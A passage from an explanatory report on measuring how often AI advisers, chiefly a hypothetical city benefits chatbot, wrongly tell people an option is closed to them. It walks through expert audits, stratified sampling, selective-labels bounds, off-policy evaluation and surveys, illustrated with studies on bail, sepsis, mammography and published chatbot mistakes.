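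Woodbury and Vroman also used the error rates to estimate that wrong refusals cost workers between $565 million and $625 million in the 1998 fiscal year, or just over 3% of regular benefits. The lower figure came from a full year of South Carolina's payment records, which they used to predict what wrongly refused workers would have received. Workers wrongly refused for low earnings lost just under 80% of what a typical correctly paid worker received, and those wrongly refused because of how they left their job lost about 55%. A city that multiplies its wrong claims by the average award may therefore overstate the loss. If wrongly refused residents lose 80% of the $1,800, the monthly figure falls from $144,000 to about $115,000.

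This audit covers only refusals a state has issued, so it would miss anyone a chatbot persuaded not to apply. The city's audit has to start instead from the conversation log, which contains far less evidence than an application.

### When reviewers repeat the mistake

Suppose a resident includes her brother's wages, which the rules exclude, when she enters her household's income. The assistant concludes that her household income is too high to qualify. An expert who reads the same conversation will probably agree, and the audit will record the assistant's closing claim as correct.

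Woodbury and Vroman's pilot gives an idea of how often a review on paper misses such errors. States already had a desk review, which scored each file on points such as whether the official had gathered enough information and applied the law correctly. The pilot put the same refusals through both the desk review and a full investigation:

| Reason for refusal | Wrong according to the investigation | Of these, passed by the desk review |
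|---|---|---|
| How the worker left the job | 81 | 27 (33%) |
| Ongoing conditions | 143 | 65 (45%) |

The wrong refusals that passed the desk review were more likely to involve something the agency could not have detected by its normal procedures. The review also failed 218 of the 821 correct refusals in the first category. Treating its failures as errors would have put the error rate there at 30% instead of 9%. The review partly tested paperwork, so an expert making a fresh decision from the same file might do better. But no expert can find a fact that isn't in the file, and Woodbury and Vroman could not reduce the number of wrong refusals that passed by changing how the review added up its scores.

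The city should therefore telephone at least some of the residents in its sample, though many won't answer. Even the federal audit closed 41% to 56% of its cases in 2024 without interviewing the worker, depending on the kind of refusal. Some officials also worried that workers would change their story once they knew why they had been refused. In the pilot, at most 7% to 10% of the errors in the two categories above involved such a change.

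If a call reveals that a resident was entitled after all, the caller must tell her. Her outcome then no longer shows what happens to people who believe wrong advice, so the city needs to follow outcomes in a separate group of residents.

Experts also make mistakes of their own. Grossman and Cormack report that two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time. Benefit rules leave less room for opinion than relevance does, but when only 2% of claims are wrong, even rare mistakes by reviewers matter. If the experts wrongly overturned one correct claim in 100, that would produce about three of the six errors in the sample. The city can correct for this if it knows how reliable its experts are:

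$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{measured share}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}$$

The detection rate is the proportion of wrong claims that the experts recognise, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of right claims that they overturn. The city can measure both by planting households in the sample whose correct answers it already knows. If the experts recognise 70% of wrong claims and overturn 0.5% of right ones, a measured error rate of 2% means a true rate of about 2.2%. If they recognised 70% but overturned no right claims, the true rate would be about 2.9%.

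A second language model would be a cheap reviewer, but it may be least likely to catch the errors the assistant makes most often. A city that uses one should test it on wrong claims its own assistant has made.

### Sampling more where the stakes are high

With a simple random sample, experts spend most of their time on claims that were right or concerned small sums. Errors often cluster. In the national figures that O'Rourke reports for 2023, 7% of refusals for low earnings were cases where the state had recalculated the worker's earnings without considering an alternative period. More than half of these refusals were wrong, and these errors made up about 36% of the total. Woodbury and Vroman also found that workers whose earnings were close to the minimum were more likely to be wrongly refused.

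The city can use such knowledge by dividing its claims into groups before it samples. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 claims concern larger benefits and households near an income limit. The city reviews 200 of those and only 100 of the other 8,000 (all figures invented):

| | High-stakes claims | Other claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the month | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 100 | 300 |
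| Found wrong | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Claims that each reviewed case represents | 10 | 80 | – |
| Estimated wrong claims | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Average award | $2,600 | $600 | – |
| Loss, if 0.4 of wrong claims stop someone | $124,800 | $19,200 | $144,000 |

The fourth row contains the weights. Each reviewed high-stakes case represents 10 claims and each other reviewed case represents 80, so the 13 errors represent 120 + 80 = 200 wrong claims. If the city left out the weights, it would divide 13 by 300 and report an error rate of 4.3%, more than double the correct estimate.

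Sampling expensive claims more heavily makes the estimate of the loss more precise. Its standard error is about 40% smaller than with a simple random sample of 300 cases, and a simple random sample would need more than 800 cases to match it. But the estimated *number* of wrong claims is slightly less precise, because it depends heavily on the lightly sampled group. If the experts had found two errors there instead of one, the estimated total would have risen from 200 to 280. Reviewing no cases from that group would be worse, because the city would never learn that it was wrong about where the errors were.

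### Waiting for the outcome

Another way to check a closing claim is to wait and see what happens to the person. Breast cancer screening suits this method because many missed tumours grow until somebody notices them. An *interval cancer* is one found after a clear screening and before the next one.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used interval cancers as the main measure in a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Sending a mammogram to only one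 radiologist implied that a second reading was unnecessary.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of those and interval cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers set 20% as the largest increase they would accept, and the upper limit falls just below that. An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The trial is good evidence that skipping second readings in this way did not cause many missed cancers, though it can't rule out a small increase.

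The 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 are not all mistakes, because some were too small to see at screening or did not yet exist. This makes the comparison group essential, since random assignment should give both groups about the same number of these unavoidable cases. Any difference beyond chance then comes from how the clinics read the mammograms.

Interval cancers are also a better measure of harm than the share of cancers found at screening. Based on the published rates, screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers than standard screening but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening, and some might never have caused any. Finding them raises the percentage in the table but may not prevent any harm.

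The trial can't separate any harm done by the AI's low risk scores from the good done by its marks. Researchers could separate them by running the AI on the comparison group's mammograms, without showing radiologists the results, and counting interval cancers among women with low scores in each group.

Such evidence also arrives late. The results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the study. They apply to version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). A deployer that updates its chatbot every few months would have changed it many times before a study like this produced results.

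### Linking a dismissed symptom to a later diagnosis

Hospitals can sometimes get an answer sooner from records they already keep. A method called SPADE ("symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error") looks for diseases that turn up suspiciously soon after a doctor has dismissed a related symptom.

A doctor in an emergency department decides that a patient's dizziness comes from a harmless ear problem and sends him home. A week later, the patient has a stroke. The doctor may have missed an early sign, or the two events may be unrelated, and it's often impossible to tell which from one patient's record. Thousands of records can show whether strokes follow this diagnosis more often than coincidence would explain.

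*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, an early study of this kind, describes two ways to search for missed diagnoses. *Looking back* starts with patients who had a stroke and checks which symptoms they reported on earlier visits. If dizziness is much more common among them than expected, the link between dizziness and stroke is worth investigating. *Looking forward* starts with everyone who went home after reporting dizziness and counts how many later had a stroke.

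In an invented example, a hospital group sends home 20,000 patients with dizziness, and 60 of them have a stroke within 30 days. Later in the year, the same patients have about 20 strokes per 30 days. The excess of 40 suggests doctors missed warning signs in about 0.2% of the patients they sent home, but the hospital can't tell which 40 of the 60 they missed. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* makes the same criticism, that SPADE measures errors on average but is hard to interpret for an individual.

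It can still help people choose which records to read. Hospitals use automatic triggers, such as an unexpected return visit, to flag possible errors, but many flagged records contain none. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes using SPADE to discard cases in which the earlier symptom has no plausible connection with the later disease. Selecting records this way finds errors efficiently, but it can't replace a random audit, because the share of errors in the selected records doesn't show their share among all patients.

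A health service with a triage chatbot could apply the same method by counting strokes among people the chatbot told to stay at home. The service would need to match conversations with hospital records, which is impossible if the chats are anonymous, so it would have to ask for identifying details and permission before the chatbot gives any advice.

The method is harder to apply to benefits. The city could pair "you do not qualify for help with rent" with an eviction filing in the next 90 days. But people ask about rent when they are already in trouble, so filings would be common soon after the question even if every answer were right. A later period for the same families would therefore be a poor baseline. A better comparison would be with families who asked the same question and whose answer ended with a way to check it.

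### Outcomes that never appear

Many wrong closing claims lead to no later event that can be counted. For example, someone whom an assistant wrongly talked out of a training course will stay in the same job. For options like these, a low number of bad outcomes is not evidence that the claims were right, so the city has to rely on its experts.

Outcomes can still show how far to trust those experts. Suppose 40 residents apply within six months despite a closing claim and receive the benefit, although their circumstances haven't changed. The city can include their original conversations in the next audit without telling the experts about the awards. If the experts agree with the assistant's "no" in 12 of the 40, they are missing about 30% of wrong claims, which gives the detection rate of 70% used above. Past application files would be an easier test, because they contain documents that a chat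 leaves out. Even 70% may be too high, because people who apply after being told not to probably have the clearest cases.

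## Estimating losses from past records

After two years, the city has records of 240,000 closing claims and of every application and award in that period. These records have *selective labels*, meaning they contain no decision for residents who believed the assistant and never applied. This makes it hard to estimate the loss from the records alone, even though they cost little to analyse and cover everyone who used the service.

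The first full treatments of this problem both concern bail. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out that a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) lacked the same data when they compared judges with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. The released defendants are not a random sample, because a judge picked them, so an algorithm could predict their behaviour well and still be badly wrong about the people in jail.

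Sometimes more than one person's choice determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge sets bail but the defendant may or may not pay it. Similarly, when an assistant gives advice, the resident decides whether to apply, and she may know things that the assistant doesn't. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of loan applicants, who probably use private information when deciding whether to accept an offer. A resident who knows that her brother's wages don't count is more likely to ignore a wrong "no". The success rate of people who applied despite a "no" is therefore a poor estimate of how often those who didn't apply would have succeeded.

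The gap can also perpetuate mistakes. If the city trained its next assistant on these records and treated everyone without an award as ineligible, the new assistant would learn to repeat the old one's errors.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 1,000 residents receive the same closing claim. Of these, 100 apply anyway and 12 get an award. If all 1,000 had applied, the success rate would have been at least 1.2%, which assumes that none of the other 900 would have succeeded. It would have been at most 91.2%, which assumes that all of them would have. In general, if *s* people succeed out of *t* who try and *n* in total:

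$$\frac{s}{n}\;\le\;\text{success rate if all had tried}\;\le\;\frac{s+(n-t)}{n}$$

Economists call this approach *partial identification* and associate it with Charles Manski. The range is so wide because the approach assumes nothing about the 900. More records of the same kind would not narrow it. With 100,000 residents, 10,000 applicants and 1,200 awards, the range would still run from 1.2% to 91.2%, because its width is the share of people who never applied.

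Outside facts can narrow the range. If tax records show that 600 of the 900 earned far too much to qualify, at most 300 could have succeeded, and the upper limit falls to 31.2%.

The estimate can be narrowed further by assuming that people who applied despite the claim had at least as good a chance of an award as those who gave up. The award rate among the 900 who gave up would then be at most 12%, so they missed no more than 108 awards. This assumption is plausible if people who apply after being told "no" tend to know the rules. But parents who work long shifts may be entitled to childcare help and too busy to question what a website tells them. If there are many such parents, the true rate could be above 12%, and the city's published upper limit would be too low.

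### Comparing two advisers

Bounds are often more useful for comparing two advisers than for judging one, because missing outcomes make no difference to the comparison wherever the two agree. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrestee, a judge chose between release on a signature and cash bail. In about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge also saw a risk score with a recommendation. The judge demanded cash in about a quarter of all cases, so nobody could observe how those people would have behaved if released on a signature.

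Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could show this despite the missing outcomes because random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases ten more of these people in one group, that group must have ten fewer unnecessary demands for cash, even though nobody knows how many unnecessary demands either group had in total.

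Researchers could also evaluate advisers that had never made a decision alone. Without seeing the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and demanded cash from 89 whom the score would have released. Suppose that 140 of the 195 then stayed out of trouble (the 140 is invented). Following the score would have added 140 unnecessary demands for cash and prevented at most 89. The score would therefore have produced at least 51 more unnecessary demands than the judge, whatever the 89 would have done if released.

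Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same method on a language model. They gave Llama 3 twelve facts about each arrestee and asked it to choose between cash bail and release without payment. The bounds were narrow enough to show that Llama 3 would have required cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did. They generally did not show that it was better than the judge at identifying people who would miss court or commit a crime. Requiring cash unnecessarily is similar to giving advice that wrongly rules out an option, because it rules out release without payment.

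Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But a city testing a new assistant on its past approvals could also use the method, because bounds could extend the test to households that never applied.

The comparison assumes that the score affected arrestees only through the judge's decision. If the judge had told them their scores and this had changed their behaviour, the two groups would no longer have been comparable. The city would likewise have to assume that the assistant influences whether people apply but not how well they fill in the form. An assistant that also explains the form could raise awards without making fewer wrong closing claims, and the city would credit the improvement to the wrong cause.

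### Off-policy evaluation

Records are much more informative if the assistant has sometimes given different advice to similar people. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the results of one rule for giving advice (the "policy") to estimate the results of another.

In an invented borderline group of 1,000 residents, the assistant can't tell who qualifies. It says "apply" to a random 10% and "don't apply" to the rest. Of the 100 who hear "apply", 12 gain an award, as do 9 of the other 900. The standard estimate of the award rate under a new policy π is:

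$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{p(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i$$

For resident *i*, *X* is what the assistant knew about her, *A* is the advice she received, and *Y* is 1 if she gained an award and 0 if not. The indicator in the numerator is 1 if the new policy would have given her the same advice and 0 otherwise. The denominator *p* is the probability that the assistant would give her the advice she received. A resident who was told to apply, but had only a 10% chance of being told so, therefore counts ten times, once for herself and nine times for similar people who were told not to.

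Always saying "apply" would lead to an estimated 12 / 0.1 = 120 awards, or 12% of the 1,000 people. Always saying "don't apply" would lead to an estimated 9 / 0.9 = 10 awards, or 1%. The difference of 11 percentage points implies that the 900 people who heard "don't apply" missed about 99 awards. But only 100 people heard "apply", so the true rate for that advice could easily be anything from 7% to 20%.

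Dividing by the probability matters when the assistant treats groups differently. For this group alone, it gives the same 12% as dividing 12 by 100. Suppose there are also 1,000 residents who look likely to qualify, of whom 900 hear "apply" and 540 of those gain an award. Across both groups, 552 of the 1,000 people who heard "apply" succeeded, or 55%. But 900 of those 1,000 people came from the second group, which contains only half of all residents. The weighted calculation gives (540 / 0.9 + 12 / 0.1) / 2,000 = 36%, which is the correct estimate of the success rate if everyone hears "apply".

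The city can also use the same records to test rules that nobody has tried, such as saying "apply" only to borderline families with a child under five. Of the 1,000 families, 400 have a child that young. They account for 9 of the 12 awards in the group that heard "apply", while families without a young child account for 5 of the 9 awards in the other group. The estimated award rate under the new rule is (9 / 0.1 + 5 / 0.9) / 1,000, or 9.6%. By this estimate, encouraging only those 400 families would produce about 80% of the awards that encouraging all 1,000 would. A simple holdout that compared two fixed forms of advice would not usually be analysed this way, though its records could be.

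These estimates require that nothing outside the records influenced who received which advice. Software that draws the advice at random meets this requirement, but a caseworker who could override it might say "apply" mostly to callers who already had their documents in order. If those callers succeed 12% of the time and others succeed 4% of the time, the formula will still give 12% for everyone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction. It gives single estimates only by assuming that, among people with the same records, chance alone determines whose outcome is known, and that everyone had a real chance of being in either the known or the unknown group. When a decision maker may have seen more than the records contain, it gives ranges for certain measures of loss instead.

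### When the assistant almost never says "apply"

The formula becomes unreliable as the 10% shrinks. The table assumes that the true success rate is 12% and that the group still contains 1,000 people:

| Share who hear "apply" | People | Each award counts as | Standard error of the estimate | Chance of seeing no awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 3.2 points | Almost none |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 10.3 points | 28% |
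| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 32.5 points | 88% |

In the last row, the estimate is either 0% or 100%, depending on one resident's outcome. If nobody is advised to apply, the formula has no outcomes to use, and the city can again calculate only worst-case bounds.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) argues that the usual corrections for biased samples fail with selective labels because some cases have practically no chance of ever getting an outcome. Its example is an offender whom the law makes ineligible for bail. Closing claims, which tell people that an option is unavailable, normally cause the same problem. An assistant that wrongly tells every self-employed parent "you do not qualify" creates a gap in the records that no weighting can fill.

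The method can work again if the assistant deliberately varies its advice a little. If 2,000 of the city's monthly closing claims concern borderline households, the assistant could tell a random 5% of them, or 100 people a month, that applying may be worthwhile. If 12% of the 1,200 people told this over a year applied successfully, that estimate would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points. At most about 1,060 people would have applied unsuccessfully.

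The city should vary its advice only where it doesn't know whether a household qualifies, and word both versions truthfully. "You may qualify" and "you probably don't qualify" can both be true for a household with a 12% chance of qualifying.

Language models also vary their advice by chance. The city could replay an old conversation 200 times and count how often the advice is "apply". If this happens 6 times, the probability is about 3%, and the residents who were told to apply in such conversations are close to a random sample that the city did not have to set up. The replays must use the same model version and settings as the original conversation. The supplier may later withdraw that version, so it is better to estimate these probabilities soon after the conversations.

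### A sepsis model that looked better than doctors

Before showing their sepsis model's advice to physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate how 6,928 past patients would have fared if doctors had always followed its recommendations on fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The model was not trained on these patients' records.

Treatment for sepsis is a sequence of decisions, one every four hours in this study, so the weights multiply. At each step, Sivaraman and colleagues divided the probability of the actual treatment under the AI's policy by its probability under the doctors':

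$$\rho=\prod_{k}\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_k\mid x_k)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_k\mid x_k)}$$

Here *a* is the treatment the patient received at step *k*, and *x* is the patient's recorded condition. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI recommends get large weights. The method, *weighted importance sampling*, then takes a weighted average of the outcomes, dividing by the sum of the weights rather than the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

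The weights can still become extreme. If doctors had a 60% chance of choosing the AI's treatment at each step, only about 42 of the 6,928 patients would receive it for ten steps in a row, and each would have a weight of roughly 165. The average patient in the data had about 30 steps. To stop a few patients from dominating the result, Sivaraman and colleagues capped the top 0.1% of weights. They also assigned a small probability, instead of zero, to treatments that differed from the AI's recommendation.

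Their score gave 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments as a patient's organs got better or worse. A positive difference favours the AI:

| Patients | Number | AI minus doctors (95% interval) | Change compared with all other patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | – |
| Abnormal results in several organ systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
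| Very different treatments all plausible | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

The AI looks clearly better than doctors overall, but doctors have the better estimate in three of the four complex groups. None of those three differences is statistically significant by itself. The drop compared with other patients is significant for the first two groups. Severity alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since the AI did about as well with the sickest patients as with the rest.

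A hospital that looked only at the first row would have concluded that following the AI was safe. For the same reason, the city should check its assistant's results for separate groups, such as self-employed parents or families who share custody. It should choose these groups before it looks at the results, because if it checks enough groups, some will look bad by chance.

The +2.97 gain is also somewhat suspect. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so it would mean very roughly ten more survivors per 100 patients. That is a large improvement for a model that agreed with the doctors' choice on fluids 68% of the time and on blood-pressure drugs 91% of the time. The records did not include the probabilities of doctors choosing each treatment, so Sivaraman and colleagues had to estimate them with another model. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment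 and the patient's survival.

If the records leave out information that guided doctors' decisions, a sign of recovery can look like a cure. One sample screen in the study recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all blood-pressure drugs, because similar patients treated this way were the least likely to die. But doctors stop these treatments when a patient is improving, and they may see the improvement at the bedside before it shows up in the data. Giving those patients large weights in the estimate would then make the AI's policy look better than it is.

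The poor results in complex cases are more believable because the expert panel in the later experiment also rated the model's single recommendations below unaided doctors' choices.

### Differences between decision makers

Past decisions may contain useful variation even if nobody planned it. Some judges release more defendants than others, and some caseworkers encourage more people to apply. When chance determines who handles a case, these differences work somewhat like an experiment.

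Lakkaraju and colleagues' *contraction* method starts with the most lenient decision makers because their records contain the most outcomes. Suppose the city's telephone system randomly assigns 1,000 callers to each of two teams. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone a team encourages applies and nobody else does.

| | Lenient team | Strict team |
|---|---|---|
| Told to apply | 800 | 500 |
| Awards | 500 | 380 |

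The city now has its assistant rank the lenient team's 800 applicants and rule out the 300 it considers least likely to qualify. If 430 of the remaining 500 received an award, the assistant chose better than the strict team, which got 380 awards from the same number of applications. But 70 of the assistant's 300 closing claims were wrong. Contraction can't test an assistant that is more lenient than the lenient team, because nobody knows whether the 200 callers that team turned away would have received awards. If the system sent easier cases to the lenient team, the comparison would make the assistant look better than it is.

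The two teams' results also show what the strict team's callers lost, without any assistant:

$$\frac{\text{awards (lenient)}-\text{awards (strict)}}{\text{told to apply (lenient)}-\text{told to apply (strict)}}=\frac{500-380}{800-500}=40\%$$

About 40% of the people whom only the lenient team would have encouraged were entitled to an award. Statisticians call the team an *instrument*, because it changes whether people try the option but should not otherwise affect the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea for training algorithms on old records when it is too late to collect new outcomes by deliberately varying the advice.

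Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied whether doctors wrongly rule out testing for heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked for patients with high predicted risk whom doctors had not tested. Leaving such a patient untested is not necessarily a mistake, since the doctor may have known something that the algorithm didn't, so they also checked what happened to these patients afterward. The untested high-risk patients went on to suffer serious health problems, including death. Comparing shifts when doctors tested more patients with shifts when they tested fewer also supported the conclusion that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients.

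Doctors also tested too many low-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A hospital that told its doctors to order fewer tests might avoid some waste but miss even more heart attacks.

Comparing shifts or teams requires assuming that chance decides who arrives when, and that the shift affects patients only through testing. The first assumption fails if a busy Saturday night brings different patients. If the shift that tests more also has better nurses, the second fails, because its patients will do better partly because of the nurses, and the benefit of testing will look too large.

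The remaining assumption, *monotonicity*, is that the lenient team encourages everyone the strict team would encourage, plus some others. It fails if one team is better at telling who qualifies. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* demonstrates this with three imaginary judges. In the equivalent example for benefits advice, each adviser sees 600 callers who are entitled and 400 who are not. The best adviser encourages 570 of the entitled callers and 20 of the others, and the worst encourages 330 and 180. The best adviser produces 240 more awards from only 80 more applications, so the formula gives an impossible success rate of 300%. That error is obvious, but a smaller difference in skill would give a wrong figure that was believable.

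A city that replaces twenty caseworkers with one assistant loses most of the variation in advice, because people with the same circumstances now tend to get the same answer. The city should therefore analyse the caseworkers' records from before the change, while the rules they applied are still in force. Updates to the assistant may create new variation. If an update stops the assistant from ruling out rent help for students, the city can compare students' awards before and after. But a rent increase in the same month could account for the difference, so the city should also check how awards changed for a group whose advice stayed the same.

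When experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the missing outcomes as failures. This is reasonable if the experts reached their opinions separately and have usually been right. If they all learned the same misreading of a rule, the method will record every family they turned away as ineligible. Agreement between 10,000 answers from one assistant is even weaker evidence, since they all come from the same model.

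### Options that people never considered

The methods so far require records of who tried an option. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), by the economists Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl, shows that under certain conditions, choices alone can reveal how often people fail to consider an option. Advice that rules out an option can cause this failure, since someone who believes a course won't admit her has no reason to compare it with others.

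Suppose 1,000 workers can stay in their current job or enrol in a training course. If they are all considering both, making the course $100 cheaper should attract about as many people as cutting their pay by $100, because each change makes the course $100 more attractive relative to the job. If the cheaper course attracts 4 more people but the pay cut sends 10 more to the course, one explanation is that many workers weren't considering the course, so they didn't notice its new price. The pay cut affected all of them and prompted some to look at alternatives. In one version of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's model, one can calculate from the size of such differences what share of people were considering the alternatives. A deployer could estimate that share for workers who used an assistant and for similar workers who didn't.

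The result assumes that $100 matters equally in both places. If people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy saving it, the same pattern will appear even if everyone considered the course. The deployer would then blame its assistant for hiding an option that people had considered and rejected.

The method also needs many choices and frequent changes in price or quality. It is better suited to a company whose assistant helps people choose insurance plans or courses than to the city, where applying for a benefit usually takes time rather than money. Even with good data, it can't distinguish a worker whom the assistant told not to bother with a course from one who never heard of it.

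## Case reports, surveys and conversation logs

Case reports and surveys depend on what people remember of the advice, such as a worker's memory that an assistant advised her against a training course. Conversation logs preserve the exact words but usually end before the person acts on the advice.

### Individual cases

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024) describes a man who had double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. He asked ChatGPT, which described disturbed vision as a possible after-effect of the procedure, and he put off getting help. Doctors later diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke.

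The title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, which is consistent with the order of events. But some people with symptoms that come and go wait anyway, and one man's history can't show how long he would have waited without the chatbot. The case does show how a claim that wrongly rules something out can sound reasonable. Double vision after the procedure could have been harmless, and the mistake was to treat that possibility as enough to rule out other causes.

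In the best-known legal dispute over a chatbot's advice, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot wrongly said that an option was available. It told a grieving passenger that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused his claim because its policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to compensate him. He learned of the error when the airline refused his claim, and he had a screenshot of the advice. If the chatbot had wrongly told him that no discount existed, he would have paid full fare and probably never learned of the mistake.

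Reporters from The Markup found that New York City's chatbot said landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with rental assistance, although city law requires them to. A tenant who believed that answer would see no point in challenging a landlord's refusal. The reporters did not document any tenant who gave up a home because of it.

Published cases show that an AI's reassurance can delay care, but not how often it does. If journals and newspapers describe 20 cases in a year, the true number is 200 if one case in ten becomes public, and 20,000 if one in a thousand does. Published cases are also unusual, because somebody discovered the mistake, connected it with the AI and wanted to talk about it. People are far more likely to do all three after a sudden illness than after failing to claim a childcare subsidy.

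### The survey behind the 14 million estimate

Surveys can reach people whose cases never become public. A survey by Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofit organisations, produced the estimate that about 14 million Americans skipped a medical visit because of AI. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 25% of adults had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in that period.

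West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) describes the 14% as people who did not see a provider "they otherwise would have seen". Both accounts paraphrase the question rather than printing it. If the paraphrase is close, the question was about options people gave up.

The 14% figure is more reliable than the headline total of 14 million. West Health puts the 25% who had ever used AI for health at just over 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Recent users are part of that group, so on these figures the total should be no higher than about 9 million. A total of 14 million would require 100 million recent users. Neither account explains the difference.

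The survey covered 5,660 adults between October and December 2025. If a quarter of them had used AI for health, the 14% represents at most about 200 people. The published margin of error for the whole sample is 2.1 percentage points, about 1.6 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. Applying the same adjustment to recent users gives a margin of at least three points, so the true share could easily be from 11% to 17%.

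Even a precise figure would not show whether the skipped visits were needed. In the same survey, 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22% said it had helped them identify problems earlier. However, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These are all users' own opinions, and someone who was wrongly reassured may not know it yet.

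People also find it hard to say what they would otherwise have done. Among recent users, 14% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they couldn't access a provider. The share who couldn't pay was 32% in households earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning at least $180,000. Someone who had no way to see a doctor might still tell a pollster that she didn't go because of the AI's answer, since that was the last thing that happened before she gave up.

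Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of the information. Raynes and Maese take this to suggest that many people make decisions on AI advice without full confidence in it. They may be right, but the 4% covers all recent users, and those who skipped a visit may have trusted the advice more than the rest. A table of trust within that group would show whether they did.

Other surveys differ on how many people use AI for health. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts the share at 32% in the past year, higher than Gallup's figure for people who had ever done so. The two organisations asked different questions a few months apart, which affects any projection to the whole country. Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the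 information helpful. Such ratings should give deployers little reassurance, since the mother with the four-year-old might well call "you do not qualify" a helpful answer because it was quick and clear.

The 14% also can't serve as the "chance that the claim stopped the person" in the working formula, because it is a share of everyone who asked an AI about health, including people who asked about recipes or side effects. If 300 of every 1,000 users heard that they needn't see a doctor, and all 140 who skipped a visit were among them, the claims stopped 47% of the people who received them. The survey also doesn't show how many users lost something by skipping a visit. The share would be 1.4% of all users if doctors would have considered 14 of the 140 visits worthwhile, and 7% if they would have considered 70 worthwhile.

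The city could run a more informative survey because it has the conversations. A week after the assistant makes a closing claim, the city could ask a random sample of the residents who received one whether they had planned to apply before they consulted the assistant, whether they have applied since, and if not, why not. It could then compare each reply with what the assistant said. People who reply will differ from those who don't, so the city should compare the two groups on logged details such as the benefit they asked about.

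### Finding closing claims in a log

The benefits assistant has about 50,000 conversations a month, too many for staff to read, so a language model can sort them first. It looks for closing claims, which are statements that rule out an option. Because these claims appear in the text, they are easier to find than options the assistant left out, which AI graders often miss.

The city first defines which statements count as closing claims. "You do not qualify" and "there's no need to apply" are obvious ones. "Most families in your position look at food assistance instead" is a less direct one. Conditional answers ("you don't qualify unless you work 20 hours a week") need their own label, as do statements of the assistant's own limits ("I can't help with rent questions").

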